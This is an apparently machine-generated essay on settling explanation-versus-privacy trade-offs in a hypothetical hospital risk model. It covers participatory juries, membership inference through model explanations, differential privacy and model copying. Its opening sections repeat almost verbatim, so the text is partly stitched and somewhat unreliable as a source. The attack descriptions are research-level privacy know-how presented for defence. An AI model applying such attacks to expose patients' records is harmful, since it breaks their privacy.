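# Participatory procedures for settling contested AI design trade-offs

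## Design trade-offs, affected people and legitimacy

A design trade-off is a choice in building a system where more of one valued property means less of another. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems involve many such choices. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to understand, and a model that better protects the privacy of the people in its data may make more mistakes. Engineers can settle many of these trade-offs on their own, but some shift benefits and risks from one group of people to another, so somebody has to decide whose interests take priority. Participatory procedures are organised ways for affected people to make these decisions or share in making them. Public authorities have used them for decades on questions such as where to put a hospital or how to spend a city's budget, but their use in software design is much newer.

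In a hypothetical but realistic case, a hospital uses a model to estimate each ward patient's chance of becoming dangerously ill in the next two days, based on their record (age, diagnoses, blood results, earlier admissions). Patients with high scores get a bed near the nurses and more frequent checks. A software company built the model from the records of patients the hospital treated over the previous ten years. Patients on the ward want reasons for their scores, and former patients want their records protected. These wishes conflict because a detailed explanation of a score can reveal information from the records used to build the model.

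### Who stands to gain and lose

An explanation is information that a person receives about how or why a system produced an output. A good one lets a patient who would otherwise see only a number notice that her record lists a heart condition she never had, or ask why a low score put her at the far end of the corridor. The former patients gain nothing from her explanation but bear its risk, which is that an outsider might work out that the hospital once treated a particular person, and for what. That risk probably falls unevenly. A woman with a rare disease in a small town has more to worry about than a man who once broke his wrist. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) takes as its first research question which groups of patients are more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

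Both groups are data subjects, people whose data trained the system or passes through it. They overlap over time, since the hospital may train its next model on today's patients. This softens the conflict a little, because someone thinking about a lifetime of hospital visits might accept some exposure of their data later in return for reasons now. But many people in the training data have moved away and will never be scored by this model, so they get nothing in return for their exposure.

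Clinicians want a different kind of explanation. *From Explainability to Action* (2025), which deals with mental health screening, sorts needs by role. Clinicians have to act within a short visit, so a one-paragraph summary often works better for them than a detailed chart of which inputs mattered. Patients need plain, sympathetic language, and administrators need an audit trail. "More explanation" therefore means different things for different groups, and a summary that only doctors can open may expose former patients less than one that every patient takes home. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) (XAI is short for explainable AI) works through a clinical alert much like the hospital's and warns that designing for the clinician first can exclude the patient, whom the decision affects most directly. It also objects to treating clinicians as a single type of user, because a senior cardiologist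 and an overburdened junior doctor differ in how much time they have and how much they trust the system.

The other two are organisations, the hospital and the company. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. It hopes for fewer missed emergencies and better answers to complaints, and it will be blamed if records leak. The company is the developer, which builds the system and can change its design. It wants to sell the same product elsewhere, and elaborate explanations cost money and may help competitors. All five are affected parties, meaning anyone whose interests the choice affects, whether or not they use the system. Former patients have the least influence over the outcome because they are not the developer's customers and are no longer the hospital's patients.

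### What measurement can settle

Part of the disagreement is factual and concerns which combinations of explanation and privacy can be built. Some methods produce explanations with a formal privacy guarantee, but according to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), they force a trade-off among the explanation's fidelity to the model, the strength of the guarantee and the usefulness of the model itself. The survey lists the privacy risk of different explanation formats among the things researchers have yet to quantify properly.

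Suppose, though, that the hospital's engineers had done the measuring and came back with these figures, which are made up for illustration:

| Setting | Patients who can correctly say what drove their score | Former patients an attacker could identify, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A: main factors, plus similar past cases | 80% | 40 |
| B: main factors, slightly blurred | 60% | 10 |
| C: every input with its exact weight | 50% | 25 |
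| D: a general description of the model | 20% | 1 |

Setting C is worse than B on both counts, so measurement is enough to rule it out for anyone who cares about these two things. Suppose the hospital scores 5,000 patients a year and the training data holds 60,000 people. Moving from D to B lets 2,000 more patients a year understand their scores and exposes 54 more former patients, or about 37 patients helped for each person exposed. Moving from B to A helps another 1,000 and exposes another 180, or fewer than six helped for each person exposed. Someone who thinks helping three patients justifies one exposure will choose A, someone who requires ten will choose B, and someone who requires fifty will choose D. Experiments on the model can't determine which ratio is right, because that is a judgment about what people owe each other.

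*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, gives interpretability versus privacy as an example of a trade-off. It adds that analysis can reveal the existence and extent of such trade-offs but does "not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff".

The table doesn't fully separate fact from value, because choosing its columns was itself a value judgement. Counting identified people treats exposing an HIV diagnosis and exposing a broken wrist as equal harms, and a former patient might reasonably reject that measure before anyone discusses the exchange rate. The rows can change as well. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, distinguish a strict trade-off, where more of one value always means less of another, from a tension that only reflects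 current technology or social arrangements. If the hospital's problem is of the latter kind, better methods may ease it, and the hospital could wait for them. But waiting would harm the patients whose decline the model would have caught.

### Why lists of principles do not choose

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many sets of principles for AI, but a set of principles may not settle a conflict between two of them. NIST's list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, for example, includes both "explainable and interpretable" and "privacy-enhanced". It treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, but it does not rank explanation against privacy. The hospital could therefore cite the framework whether it adopted A or D.

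One option is to write a ranked list of principles, and a UK House of Lords committee came close to doing this for explanation. It said that deploying an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life is unacceptable unless the system can fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that this would rule out a diagnostic tool that outperforms doctors but whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, even if everyone using it agrees that the benefit is worth it. They also point out what seems to me the main difficulty with principles, which is that people widely agree on a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to almost nothing, and some dissent once a principle is specific enough to guide action.

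## Design trade-offs, affected people and legitimacy

A design trade-off is a choice in building a system where more of one valued property means less of another. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems involve many such trade-offs. A more accurate model may be harder to understand, and a model that better protects the privacy of people in its data may make more mistakes. Engineers can settle many of these choices on their own, but some shift benefits and risks from one group of people to another, so someone has to decide whose interests take priority. Participatory procedures are organised ways for affected people to make or share in these decisions. Public authorities have used them for decades on questions such as where to put a hospital or how to spend a city's budget. Applying them to software design is much newer.

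In a hypothetical but realistic case, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's chance of becoming dangerously ill in the next two days, based on their age, diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions. Patients with high scores get a bed near the nurses and more frequent checks. A software company built the model from the records of people the hospital treated over the previous ten years. Current patients want reasons for their scores, while former patients want their records protected. These wishes conflict because a detailed explanation can reveal information from the records used to build the model.

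### Who stands to gain and lose

Here, an explanation is information that a person receives about how or why a system produced an output. A patient who would otherwise have only a number can use a good explanation to notice that her record lists a heart condition she never had, or to ask why a low score put her at the far end of the corridor. The former patients gain nothing from her explanation, but it might let an outsider work out that the hospital once treated one of them, and for what. That risk probably falls unevenly. A woman with a rare disease in a small town has more to worry about than a man who once broke his wrist. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) takes as its first research question which groups of patients are more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

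Both groups are data subjects, people whose data trained the system or passes through it. They also overlap over time, since the hospital may train its next model on data from today's patients, and this softens the conflict a little. Someone considering a lifetime of hospital visits might accept some exposure of their data later in return for an explanation now. But many people in the training data have moved away and will never need an explanation from this model.

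*From Explainability to Action* (2025), a paper on mental health screening, finds that clinicians, patients and administrators need different explanations. A clinician has to act within a short visit, so a one-paragraph summary often works better than a detailed chart of which inputs mattered. Patients need plain and sympathetic language, and administrators need an audit trail. "More explanation" therefore means different things for different roles, and a summary that only doctors can open may expose former patients less than one that every patient takes home. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), where XAI stands for explainable AI, works through a clinical alert much like the hospital's and warns that a designer who starts from the clinician can shut out the patient, whom the decision affects most directly. It also objects to treating clinicians as a single type of user, because a senior cardiologist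 and an overburdened junior doctor may differ in how much time they have and how much they trust automation.

The remaining two parties are organisations. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. It hopes for fewer missed emergencies and better answers to complaints, and it will take much of the blame if records leak. The company is the developer, which builds the system and can change its design. It wants to sell the same product elsewhere, and elaborate explanations cost money and may help competitors. All five are affected parties, meaning anyone whose interests the choice affects, whether or not they use the system. Former patients have the least influence over the outcome because they are not the developer's customers and the hospital no longer sees them.

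### What measurement can settle

Part of the disagreement is about facts, specifically which combinations of explanation and privacy are possible to build. Some methods can produce explanations with a formal privacy guarantee. According to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), these methods involve a trade-off between the explanation's fidelity, the strength of the guarantee and the usefulness of the model, and researchers still have to rigorously quantify the privacy risk of different explanation formats.

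Suppose, though, that the hospital's engineers had done the measuring and came back with these figures, invented for illustration:

| Setting | Patients who can correctly say what drove their score | Former patients an attacker could identify, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A: main factors, plus similar past cases | 80% | 40 |
| B: main factors, slightly blurred | 60% | 10 |
| C: every input with its exact weight | 50% | 25 |
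| D: a general description of the model | 20% | 1 |

Setting C is worse than B on both counts, so measurement can rule it out for anyone who cares only about these two things. The choice among A, B and D depends on how many patients must be helped to justify exposing one person, which no experiment on the model can determine. Suppose the hospital scores 5,000 patients a year and the training data holds 60,000 people. Moving from D to B lets 2,000 more patients a year understand their scores and exposes 54 more former patients, or about 37 patients helped for each person exposed. Moving from B to A helps another 1,000 a year and exposes another 180, or fewer than six helped for each person exposed. Someone who thinks helping ten patients justifies one exposure will choose B, someone who would demand fifty will choose D, and someone content with three will choose A.

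The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk management framework. It gives interpretability against privacy as an example of a trade-off. NIST writes that analyses can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but "they do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff".

The table separates fact from value less cleanly than it appears to, because choosing its columns involved a value judgement. Counting identified people treats the exposure of an HIV diagnosis and of a broken wrist as equal harms, and a former patient might reasonably reject that measure before anyone discusses how to weigh one column against another. The rows can also change. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, distinguish a strict trade-off,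 where more of one value always means less of another, from a tension that only reflects current technology or social arrangements. If better methods could ease the hospital's problem, the hospital might wait for them, but waiting would harm the patients whose decline the model would have caught.

### Why lists of principles do not choose

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many sets of principles for AI, but these do not settle the hospital's choice. For example, NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include "explainable and interpretable" and "privacy-enhanced". NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, but it does not rank explanation against privacy. The hospital could therefore cite the framework whether it adopted A or D.

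One way to settle these trade-offs would be to write a ranked list of principles. A UK House of Lords committee came close to this for explanation when it declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. Whittlestone and colleagues object that such a rule ignores cases like a diagnostic tool that outperforms doctors but whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, where all its users might agree that the benefit is worth it. They also point out that a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" wins wide agreement because it commits its signatories to almost nothing, whereas many people disagree with any principle specific enough to guide action. The ranking would also depend on who wrote it. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, compared guidelines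 from public, expert and private bodies and found that they put different principles first. A ranking would give the hospital an answer, but it wouldn't give the losing side a reason to accept that ranking.

### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy makes a decision rightly binding on people who disagree with it, and it differs from correctness. A former patient may think that setting B exposes too many people and still accept that the hospital was entitled to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) attributes a similar distinction to the philosopher John Rawls, for whom institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Most of this literature concerns states, which can force people to obey. A hospital lacks that power, but a patient in an emergency cannot choose another hospital, and a former patient cannot easily remove her record from a trained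 model, so the question of legitimacy applies to hospitals reasonably well.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision is rightful, and surveys can measure it. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this descriptive sense. He thought faith in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit does, which is one reason organisations want to be seen as legitimate.

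People can be wrong about whether a decision is legitimate. Suppose the hospital picks setting A in a private meeting with the developer. It then invites comments for a month but reads none of them, never contacts the former patients, and puts up posters about "the system our patients designed". A survey finds that 85 per cent of patients consider the decision rightful, but their belief rests on a falsehood. Now suppose instead that the hospital gives both groups a fair hearing, publishes the evidence and adopts what they recommend, but a false rumour then spreads that the developer paid the participants. In this case, the survey finds that only 30 per cent of patients consider the decision rightful. On most accounts the rumour does not make the decision less legitimate, though it will cause the hospital difficulty. A hospital that relied only on the survey would favour the first procedure.

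### How such choices usually get made

The most common way to settle a trade-off is probably for the developer to decide, sometimes without noticing there is a choice. An engineer picks a default format for explanations and the product ships with it. The engineer knows the system better than anyone else involved, but works for a company with its own stake in the decision. Market choice is supposed to correct for this, since hospitals can buy from a competitor. That gives hospitals a say, and patients a little influence through them, but it gives none to people in the training data, because they aren't customers.

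A regulator can set one rule for every hospital and enforce it, but it still has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, and a general rule may fit a cancer clinic and an emergency ward badly. Courts get involved when someone complains. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a problem similar to the hospital's. An Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation. If a company believes the explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which then balances the rights at issue,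 according to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, by the technology-law society SCL. This procedure can resolve an individual complaint, but the hospital has to fix a setting for thousands of patients before any of them complains, and the 60,000 people in its data would not ordinarily be parties to one patient's claim.

The remaining way to settle these trade-offs is participation. Whittlestone and colleagues hold that strict trade-offs call for a political process with extensive public engagement, though they do not design one. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that AI regulation is so complex, ambiguous and contested that policymakers do better to treat it as a matter for deliberation than as a technical exercise. The argument from contestation applies directly to the hospital. The argument from complexity is weaker, because complexity is also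 the usual reason for leaving decisions to experts.

### Forms of participation

"Participation" covers very different activities. The OECD's *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* (2022) describe eight methods, including providing information, open meetings, public consultation and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. The guidelines distinguish citizens, meaning any inhabitants of a place, from stakeholders, which include organisations. An individual former patient needs time, information and perhaps payment to take part on similar terms to a patients' association, which usually has staff and a clear position.

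How organisers recruit participants strongly affects who takes part. An open call lets anyone come, but research that the OECD cites shows that those who do tend to be older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. In a closed call, organisers invite people for their experience or role. In a civic lottery, they invite a random sample, then draw from those who accept so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and income.

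A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lottery to resemble a population, that learns about an issue, deliberates and reports. When participants deliberate, they exchange reasons and are prepared to change their views before deciding. According to Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, random selection distinguishes mini-publics from other deliberative exercises because it gives everyone an equal chance of a seat and brings in people who would never answer an open call.

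A citizens' jury is a mini-public of about 12 to 24 people that hears witnesses for several days and answers set questions. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed it in the United States in 1971. The format has since become less strict. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė counted 115 processes of this type for the OECD, with an average of 34 participants and about four days of meetings. Citizens' assemblies are larger and longer, averaging 90 people and nearly 19 days. A jury is a more realistic size for a single design choice in one hospital.

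### The stages of a procedure

A participatory procedure begins when someone frames the question. Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, asks for a neutral question in plain language, tied to a defined problem. "How much privacy should former patients give up so that others can understand their care?" is not neutral, because it assumes that they should give up some. A better question is "Which of these settings should the hospital use, if it uses the model at all?" The decision must also still be open. In *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*, a chapter of its guidelines, the OECD advises against involving citizens once the decision has been taken, as it would have been if a signed contract already specified setting B.

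Next the organisers choose a population and select participants from it. A lottery among the city's residents would produce a fair cross-section, but it might not include anyone with a rare disease represented in the training data.

Participants then have to learn about the issue by reading briefing papers and questioning witnesses, who in the hospital's case might include the developer's engineer, a privacy researcher, a nurse and a former patient. Farrell and colleagues want experts to contribute their expertise without being members, and they want participants to know which speakers represent an interest. Participants should also see the table of settings at this stage and have a chance to challenge its columns.

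Members then deliberate, mostly in small groups. Farrell and colleagues suggest tables of seven or eight with a trained facilitator, and Chwalisz sets a minimum of four full days for the whole process unless organisers can justify less. The group must finally reach a result by a show of hands, a secret ballot or a common statement that records where members still disagree. For an AI system, the result must also be precise enough to implement. A recommendation such as "Explanations should be clearer, and privacy matters" would not help an engineer decide what to build.

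The last issue is uptake, the extent to which a procedure's result changes the system the developer builds or the deployer uses. Scholars disagree about whether a mini-public's recommendations should bind the body that commissioned it, and Farrell and colleagues warn that a sponsor that is free to treat them as advice can adopt only the ones it likes. They recommend deciding in advance how the sponsor will handle the results, and Chwalisz also recommends that the sponsor publicly commit to responding or acting. In the hospital's case, both the hospital and the developer would have to make that commitment, because the hospital can convene a jury but only the developer can change the model.

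## How explaining an AI decision can cost someone privacy

The hospital's dilemma rests on the claim that explaining one patient's score can expose another person's record. Some explanations and models carry this risk and others carry almost none, depending largely on the kind of explanation and how the developer trained the model.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature-based explanation gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's score. A patient might learn that her blood pressure counted most and her age hardly at all. Some methods calculate these numbers from the model's gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each input changes. Others use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, one of the best known of these, runs many slightly altered copies of the patient's record through the model and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores.

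An example-based explanation shows the patient past cases that shaped her score. In one version, the software calculates how the score would have changed if a given record had been missing from the training data, then shows the few records that made the most difference. The "similar past cases" in setting A are an explanation of this kind.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the record that would have produced a different result. For example, a patient might learn that she would have stayed in the low-risk group if her potassium level had been 4.1 instead of 5.9.

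Example-based explanations leak most obviously, because they consist of other people's records. Deleting the names may not help much, since an age, an admission date and a rare diagnosis can be enough to recognise a neighbour. Feature-based and counterfactual explanations leak because a model often behaves differently on the records it was trained on. Training makes the model confident about those records, which puts them far from the decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. Small changes to the inputs then barely affect the answer, so gradient-based feature scores tend to be small, and a counterfactual has to change the record more to flip the answer. Small scores or a large counterfactual change therefore hint that the record was in the training data.

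### Measuring a leak

Membership inference means testing whether a developer used a particular person's record in training. The tester usually has the record already and learns only whether it was used, but that can be sensitive. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, give the example of a model that picks treatments for one disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record helped to train it also learns that the patient has the disease. Membership in the ward model's data shows only that the hospital treated someone in the past ten years, which is less sensitive for a general hospital than for a psychiatric clinic.

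Researchers measure leakage by how often such tests succeed. Early studies reported average accuracy, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Later ones often report the share of members a tester can identify while wrongly naming only one non-member in a thousand. At that error rate, guessing would find 0.1 per cent of members. Huang and colleagues prefer this measure because a tester who is certain about a few people does more harm than one who is slightly better than chance about everybody.

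### What the experiments found

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, carried out the first extensive tests of whether explanations reveal that a record was in a model's training data. They trained neural networks on six datasets and tested them on mixtures in which half the records came from the training data. For one of the two medical datasets, which held records of hospital stays in Texas with 6,170 features each, gradient-based explanations revealed whether a record had been used in training. For the other, which held records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals with 127 features each, the tests did no better than guessing.

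The likely reason is memorisation. The Texas model was right on 98 per cent of its training records but only 52 per cent of new ones, while the model for the diabetic patients was right on 64 and 61 per cent. The hospital could run the same comparison on its own model before it releases any explanations. Shokri and colleagues also tried combining the explanation with the model's prediction and its error on each record, but this worked no better than the best single source. In those tests, someone who could already see detailed predictions gained little from the explanations.

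Example-based explanations did much worse. The researchers trained simpler models on 2,000 of the diabetic patients' records and requested the five most influential past cases for each of those patients. In 63 per cent of cases, the patient's own record came back, which proves that it was in the training data. For children under ten, the figure was 100 per cent. They made up only 0.2 per cent of the data, or about four children per model, so the exact figure is unreliable, but unusual records do tend to have more influence on a model. The woman with the rare disease faces the same risk. Small groups aren't always more exposed, though. In census data on income, people under 20 almost never appeared among the influential cases, probably because nearly all of them earned little and the model could learn that from any of them.

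The tests did no better than chance against LIME. Shokri and colleagues doubted that this was good news, because LIME's altered copies may look unlike any real patient. An explanation of how the model treats such copies may be private only because it contains so little information.

LIME did leak information in a stronger test by Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), whose paper *DeepLeak* covers 15 explanation methods and three sets of images. On pictures of traffic signs, LIME explanations let the researchers identify 21.5 per cent of members while wrongly naming one non-member in a thousand. They then altered the explanations, either by tuning each method's own settings or by capping the largest numbers, deleting the smallest and adding random noise. These changes cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent across methods and reduced usefulness by no more than 3.3 per cent on average. LIME's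 figure on the traffic signs fell to 0.13 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

This is impressive for a simple fix, but "usefulness" here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every patient would be perfectly stable but uninformative. No patients or doctors took part, so the share of ward patients who understand their scores could fall by much more than 3.3 per cent. The test may also overstate the original leak. In its ordinary form, it identified between 0.07 and 0.52 per cent of members for seven methods on one set of images. The high rates came after the researchers trained it with non-members from a different source, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources' images apart.

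In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactuals. One of their models used brainwave readings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. A tester who saw only its predictions judged correctly whether a record had been in the training data 58 per cent of the time. Adding counterfactuals raised this to 77 per cent, so the explanations clearly revealed more than the predictions alone, unlike in the 2019 tests. These data are very different from hospital records, so the hospital should give more weight to the direction of the result than to its size.

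### Differential privacy

A defence that passes current tests may fail later ones, as happened with LIME. Cresswell (2025) argues in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that a failed attack does not show a system is safe, because a stronger attack could exist. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting what any attack could achieve.

Let D be the hospital's data and D′ the same data with one record added or removed. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model on the data and releasing it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

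Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy loss, ε, bounds how much an output can reveal about one person. At ε = 0, the output must be equally probable with or without that person's record, so it reveals nothing about whether the record was there. In practice, developers usually replace this pure form of the definition with a looser version, which Cresswell also gives, that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

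The inequality translates into something a non-specialist can judge. Suppose an observer thinks a woman is as likely to be in the data as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. When the observer sees the output, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much more probable the output is with her record than without it. The inequality caps that factor at e^ε. The odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An observer who starts with less suspicion also ends with less. If the 60,000 former patients all live in a city of 600,000, a stranger might start at 10 per cent:

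| Privacy loss (ε) | Most the odds can grow | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 69% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.7% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far below them. Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their fixes with private training at ε between 8 and 10. The limit guarantees almost no protection at those values, but leakage from most of the explanation methods still fell steeply.

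The definition protects one record, but a person may have several. If the hospital stores a patient's three admissions as separate records, removing her means applying the inequality three times, and the cap becomes e^(3ε). At ε = 1, her ceiling is then 95 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a patient with one admission. The sickest patients would get the weakest protection unless the developer treats each person's admissions as a single record.

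### Where to add the noise

*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) describes a method that builds each feature-based explanation in small steps and adds noise at every step. However, privacy losses accumulate across explanations. If the hospital explains 5,000 scores a year at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 50, which is too high to guarantee meaningful privacy. A finer calculation, which accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure, lowers the total to about 4, but that covers only one year.

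Patel and colleagues reduce this privacy loss by reusing earlier explanations. Reusing a noisy explanation that the hospital has already released causes no further privacy loss, so the software can start from the explanation for a similar earlier patient and take fewer noisy steps. Their error bound also shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of records grows, so a large hospital can offer better explanations than a small clinic at the same ε. However, the guarantee mainly covers the records used to produce explanations, and gives only modest extra protection to the records that trained the model.

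The alternative is private training, in which the developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds noise to each update. Cresswell explains that no later use of a differentially private procedure's output can weaken its guarantee. The hospital could therefore explain the finished model any number of times without further reducing former patients' privacy, as long as each explanation draws only on the model and the current patient's record.

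That condition is easy to break. Ezzeddine and colleagues' software used the training data to generate counterfactuals, so the model's privacy guarantee did not cover the counterfactuals. With private training at ε = 3, the tester's accuracy was 27 per cent without counterfactuals and 79 per cent with them. The lower figure is odd, because guessing on a yes-or-no test should be right about half the time. The higher figure shows no better protection than the result without private training. Ben Hmida and colleagues found something similar with ProtoDash, a method that explains a prediction by showing representative examples. On one set of images, private training reduced ProtoDash's leakage only from 14.9 to 13.8 per cent. Private training therefore won't make setting A's past cases safe if the hospital wants to use them.

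Private training can also make a model less accurate. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' brainwave experiment, accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 90 per cent at ε = 10 and 82 per cent at ε = 1. Huang and colleagues had better results with image models that had first been trained on other pictures and used the protected data only in the final stage. Making that stage private sharply reduced leakage through explanations while accuracy stayed high. A developer with a good source of non-sensitive medical data might be able to do the same.

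Privacy measures may also make explanations worse. In *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) trained 128 models on 11 datasets, with and without privacy measures, and applied nine feature-based explanation methods to them. Differential privacy made the explanations harder to interpret and sometimes less faithful to the model's actual behaviour. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were less affected. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that private training barely affected their counterfactuals, but they measured how small the suggested changes were, and a model that the noise has made less accurate can still suggest small changes to a patient.

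Cresswell describes how private training tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, because it limits the influence of the records that are hardest for a model to fit, and these often come from such groups. Private training would protect the past record of the woman with the rare disease, but it might also make her score less accurate the next time she was ill.

Private training also does not protect the person receiving the explanation. If a printed sheet lists HIV medication as a main reason for a patient's score, a visitor can read it. Cresswell notes that a developer can protect recipients by adding noise to their explanations, but they would then get different reasons each time they asked. For a ward patient, controlling who sees the sheet is probably more useful.

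### The frontier of available settings

The frontier is the set of options that no other available option beats, where beating means being at least as good on every count and better on at least one. In the hospital's original table, every setting except C was on the frontier. Better methods add new options. Suppose the developer tries two of them and measures a third effect as well, the emergencies that the model misses (all figures are again invented):

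| Setting | Patients who can correctly say what drove their score | Former patients an attacker could identify, per 10,000 | Emergencies missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: main factors, plus similar past cases | 80% | 40 | 20 |
| B: main factors, slightly blurred | 60% | 10 | 20 |
| D: a general description of the model | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| E: main factors, with tuned settings and noise | 60% | 4 | 20 |
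| F: main factors, from a privately trained model | 55% | 2 | 24 |

Better engineering made setting E possible, and E beats B, so B drops out. Moving from D to E lets 2,000 more patients a year understand their scores and exposes 18 more former patients, or about 111 patients helped for each person exposed. Someone who required at least fifty patients helped for each person exposed used to choose D, and someone who required ten used to choose B. If they consider only explanation and privacy, both now choose E, which settles part of the earlier disagreement. Someone who requires only three still prefers A, because moving from E to A helps between four and five patients for each person exposed.

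Setting F stays on the frontier because it exposes fewer people than E. But it also misses four more emergencies in every hundred, so it protects former patients partly by putting patients on the ward at greater risk of death. Describing F as a purely technical improvement would leave out the ward patients, who have the most to lose.

An engineer fills in the column on former patients by running known attacks, so a capable attacker could do at least as much as the column shows. A differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on what any attacker could do. If that limit is far above the measured results, participants should see both.

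### When a measured trade-off is a real conflict

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model does not necessarily mean that the values behind them conflict. The paper is about trade-offs of accuracy with fairness and with interpretability, but much of the reasoning also applies to privacy.

Requiring a property besides accuracy, such as interpretability, limits the developer to a smaller set of models. The best model in that set can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but it may match it or come close, because many quite different models can be almost equally accurate. The requirement meaningfully reduces accuracy only if no model that meets it comes within a small margin of the best one. A developer who tells the hospital that privacy reduces accuracy should therefore be able to show that it looked for a model with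 both.

Fazelpour also names three considerations that affect what a trade-off means in practice, all of which matter on the ward: whether the measured property serves the value it stands for, how the model fits with the rest of the system, and how things change over time.

People usually want an explanation for some further purpose. If a patient mainly wants to catch errors, the hospital can show her the record that the model used. She can then spot an error, such as a heart condition she never had, without learning anything about former patients. Differential privacy may also fail to address people's concerns. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, object that it leaves out how organisations collect and use personal data. They cite a Pew survey in which 64 per cent of US adults were uncomfortable with their data being shared with outside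 research groups, even to improve society. A former patient who objects to a company profiting from her illness would need a say over the use of her record, which a smaller ε does not give her.

The privacy risk also depends on the rest of the system, because most of these experiments assume a tester who can submit any record and see the explanation. A ward patient gets only one printed explanation, about herself. If nobody outside the hospital can query the model and the hospital logs every request by staff, feature-based explanations and counterfactuals become much harder to exploit. Example-based explanations remain a problem because each printout shows somebody else's case. The hospital's original figures could therefore greatly overstate the risk of B while being mostly accurate for A.

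The effects over time can be good or bad. Patients who correct their records improve the data for the next model, while a publicised leak may lead people to withhold information from their doctors. A conflict is real if one group must still lose for another to gain after the hospital has considered all this. The conflict between E and A is probably real, because some patients will understand a comparable case better than a list of factors, and that case has to come from another patient.

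### Privacy and trade secrets

Explanations can also help a competitor copy a model. *Translating theory into practice*, a paper on biomedical AI, reports that researchers working with standard image datasets found that gradient-based explanations could cut the number of queries needed to reconstruct a model by a factor of 1,000. The company that built the ward model has reason to worry about this, and when talking to the hospital it may group this risk with the risk to former patients under "confidentiality" or "data protection".

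Copying the model costs the company sales, whereas membership inference exposes patients. Shokri and colleagues make the same distinction and add that copying a model's behaviour is unavoidable as long as people can use it. The two risks also need different remedies. If the developer trained the model privately at a small ε, publishing the entire model would cause no further privacy loss for the people in the data, but it would reveal the company's secret.

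This suggests that the hospital can separate privacy objections from commercial ones by asking the developer whether it would still object to detailed explanations of a privately trained model. If it would, its objection is about secrecy or cost, and participants can weigh that as a commercial interest. The separation is imperfect for a model without private training, because someone who has copied the model can run tests on the copy unobserved.

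### What the law already settles

The law may rule out some of the settings participants would otherwise be free to choose. In the European Union, the main authority is the 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, about a customer whom a telephone operator refused a €10-a-month contract after a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains that the case depended on Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

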